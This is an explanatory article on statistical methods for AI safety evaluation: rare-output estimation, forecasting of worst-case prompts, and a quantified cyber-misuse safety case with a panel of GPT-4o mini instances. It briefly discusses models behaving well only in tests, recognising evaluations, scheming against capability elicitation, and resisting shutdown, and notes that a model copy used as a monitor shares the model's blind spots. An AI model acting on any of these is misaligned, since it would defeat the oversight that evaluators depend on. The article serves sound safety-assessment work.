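Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so testers can collect many different answers to one prompt. Those answers are independent trials of that prompt, but they provide no direct evidence about other prompts.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each, always solving ten of them and never solving the other ten. Its success rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, because repeating a task added no information and there were effectively only 20 trials. An analyst who counted 100 independent trials would get a standard error of 5 points. A *hierarchical* Bayesian model avoids this mistake by giving each task its own success probability, treating those probabilities as draws from a common distribution, and estimating that distribution from all the results together.

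In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a framework and software package for this kind of analysis. It is meant particularly for expensive evaluations with few results. It estimates how well models perform in an evaluation and how uncertain that estimate is, not how likely a model is to cause harm. To estimate the likelihood of harm, an assessor would still have to show that the evaluation tasks represent real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

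Every copy of a model also has the same flaws. A prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will usually work on the others, so one published prompt can cause thousands of failures in a day. Using a second copy as a monitor may not help much, because an input that misleads the first copy may mislead the monitor too. Multiplying their failure probabilities would be wrong because, as with two versions of a program, their failures are not independent.

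Models also change often. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-5.6 after its release. Gathering a long enough record is easier than it is for cars, because a model that handles a billion prompts a day collects 10,000 trials in about a second. But nobody examines most of the answers, so a model with no known failures may have failed without anyone noticing.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs are so rare that random testing would practically never produce one. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, looked for better ways to estimate the probabilities of such outputs in three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of *tokens* (words or parts of words) drawn independently at random. The rare event was that the model ranked a chosen token as the most likely to come next.

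They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of computer code. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to work.

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the event more common, and corrects for the change:

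P(event) = average over inputs x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[event occurs on x],

where p(x) is the original probability of x. Suppose the event occurs on 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from q, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times as likely under q as under p. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to find a suitable q.

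The second approach, *activation extrapolation*, needs no example of the event. Just before they output a token, these models represent the input as a list of 512 numbers. The main method splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent. The 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token.

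Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

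The ranking also depended on a correction that an assessor could not make in practice, because it used a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton applied it to each method's estimates, partly because many of the estimates were zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this correction and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Such an estimate is as misleading as a failure rate of zero after a short road test.

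Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. At each stage it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the chosen token, generates variations on them, and estimates the probability of reaching that stage from the previous one. The final estimate is the product of these probabilities, so thirty stages with a probability of one half each give about 10⁻⁹. The variations come from a distribution fitted to the model's internal states, and in some cases a poor fit made the estimate much too low.

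The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. Under Wu and Hilton's score, the penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The older recombination method did better under that score because it tends to overestimate. When the score treated both kinds of error about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. A regulator may prefer overestimates, but the older method's tendency to produce them appeared in experiments on small models and is not guaranteed, unlike the worst case in conservative Bayesian inference.

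Two other methods from 2026 work with complete answers rather than single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a given prompt produces harmful answers. It samples from a version of the model whose internal states the researchers have pushed towards harmful behaviour, then corrects for the change. The study compares its estimates from 500 samples with ordinary estimates from 10,000. This comparison is a useful check for rates above about one in 1,000, but 10,000 samples would usually contain no example of something that happens once in a million answers.

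*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts sampling effort to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models.

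Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually expose a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers would define a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it. This probability could be extremely small. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if the bad behaviour depended on two particular tokens in fixed positions, a uniformly random input would contain them with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the range they tested. For ten tokens, the probability would be about 10⁻⁴⁷.

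### Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, asked how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment would be, given a small sample of similar prompts. For each prompt, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 still has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so testers can learn something even if none of their tests produces a harmful answer.

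Suppose a deployment receives 1,000 prompts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of eliciting a harmful answer. The highest elicitation probability is only 0.1%, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast three things separately: the highest elicitation probability, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer.

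Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten worst prompts in the sample. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same fraction. If Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000, that fraction is two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

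| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the sample. If the second figure had been 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last figure would have been about 1 in 25.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The simpler method transforms the elicitation probabilities of all the prompts in the sample and fits a bell curve to the results.

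| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is an advantage for safety, but a forecast that is too low in a third of cases is not a conservative bound.

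Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well in multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may differ from how it acts as an agent.

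Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. They checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. They think the method could reach much further, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the fitted line by a factor of a million, and the worst prompts at that scale might be of a kind the sample did not contain.

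### A safety case for cyber misuse

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs more than the probability of certain outputs. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in the claim that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They started from a published template for an *inability* argument, an argument that the model is not capable of causing the harm.

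The template divides the claim into two parts: that the model would not give attackers significant help with known kinds of cyberattack, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model for unknown kinds of attack, so the second part relies on a response after release. Monitoring must detect a new kind of attack within one day. The developer must then revise the safety case within five more days and take the model offline within another day.

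Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to input probabilities they had made up to illustrate the method. For each step, they multiplied confidence in the claim, given the evidence, by confidence in the condition that makes the evidence relevant.

| Step | Claim, given the evidence | Side condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case | 90% | 90% | 81% |
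| Take the model offline | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the three products gives the 22% stated earlier, and 80% confidence that these steps together are enough lowers the result to 17%. Adding the doubts instead gives a lower limit of zero. For 95% confidence in this small part of the case, each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events, and the full case has many more parts.

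The multiplication treats the seven inputs as independent, although the same staff and budget might support all three steps. Dependence among the inputs could make the result higher or lower. Better statistics would not remove the more basic concerns that new attacks could go unnoticed for many weeks, as they have in the past, and that managers might resist taking a profitable model offline.

Another argument in the case is that a week's delay would be tolerable, because no past attack of a new kind caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. This resembles a "proven in use" argument that relies on a record from different conditions, since people carried out the past attacks without such a model. The count also begins at detection, so it excludes any damage done before then, even if an attack went unnoticed for weeks.

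The exercise was still useful for comparing doubts. Barrett and colleagues assumed that resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence in that claim from 60% to 85%, and the total from 17% to 25%. Resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise the total only to 20%. The developers could therefore investigate detection first, or reduce the model's ability to invent attacks so that less depended on detecting them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are more useful for such comparisons than as a measure of absolute confidence, and that producing them improves the case.

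### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain some of the inputs with the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers replaced the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They ran up to five rounds and gave more weight in the final figure to instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

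They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, but also less extreme. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 35% of the events happened, someone who answered 35% to every question would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

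The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to the cyber case would hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the objections that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get round the training used to reveal their abilities. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to deal with most of the objections.

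Across ten repetitions, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, which human panels often are not, but this is only weak evidence that it is accurate. The 50 panel members are copies of one model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would be about as informative as two independent experts. A panel of different models and people would be a better test, especially if it first forecast events closely related to the subject of the safety case.

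### Evidence from before the final tests

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI use the name of an established engineering method but follow too little of the method itself. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case develops with the system from its first design until its retirement. Engineers identify hazards, choose designs that reduce them, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the work on AI instead focuses on whether a finished model passes its tests before release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their development, not only because none crashed in testing.

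They also criticise the cyber template for not explaining why its evidence is enough to support its claim about new attacks. Barrett and colleagues partly address this in their version by dividing the claim into steps and stating the conditions for each. The wider complaint still applies, because the steps still concern a finished model and what happens after its release.

The missing evidence from development could have justified a Bayesian prior. Without it, an assessor has to rely on clean tests, which the model may recognise. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's training to limit its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Even before testing, a developer who did this would have some reason to expect fewer dangerous answers. To turn that reason into a prior probability, the developer would need a record of how well the same measure had worked on earlier models.
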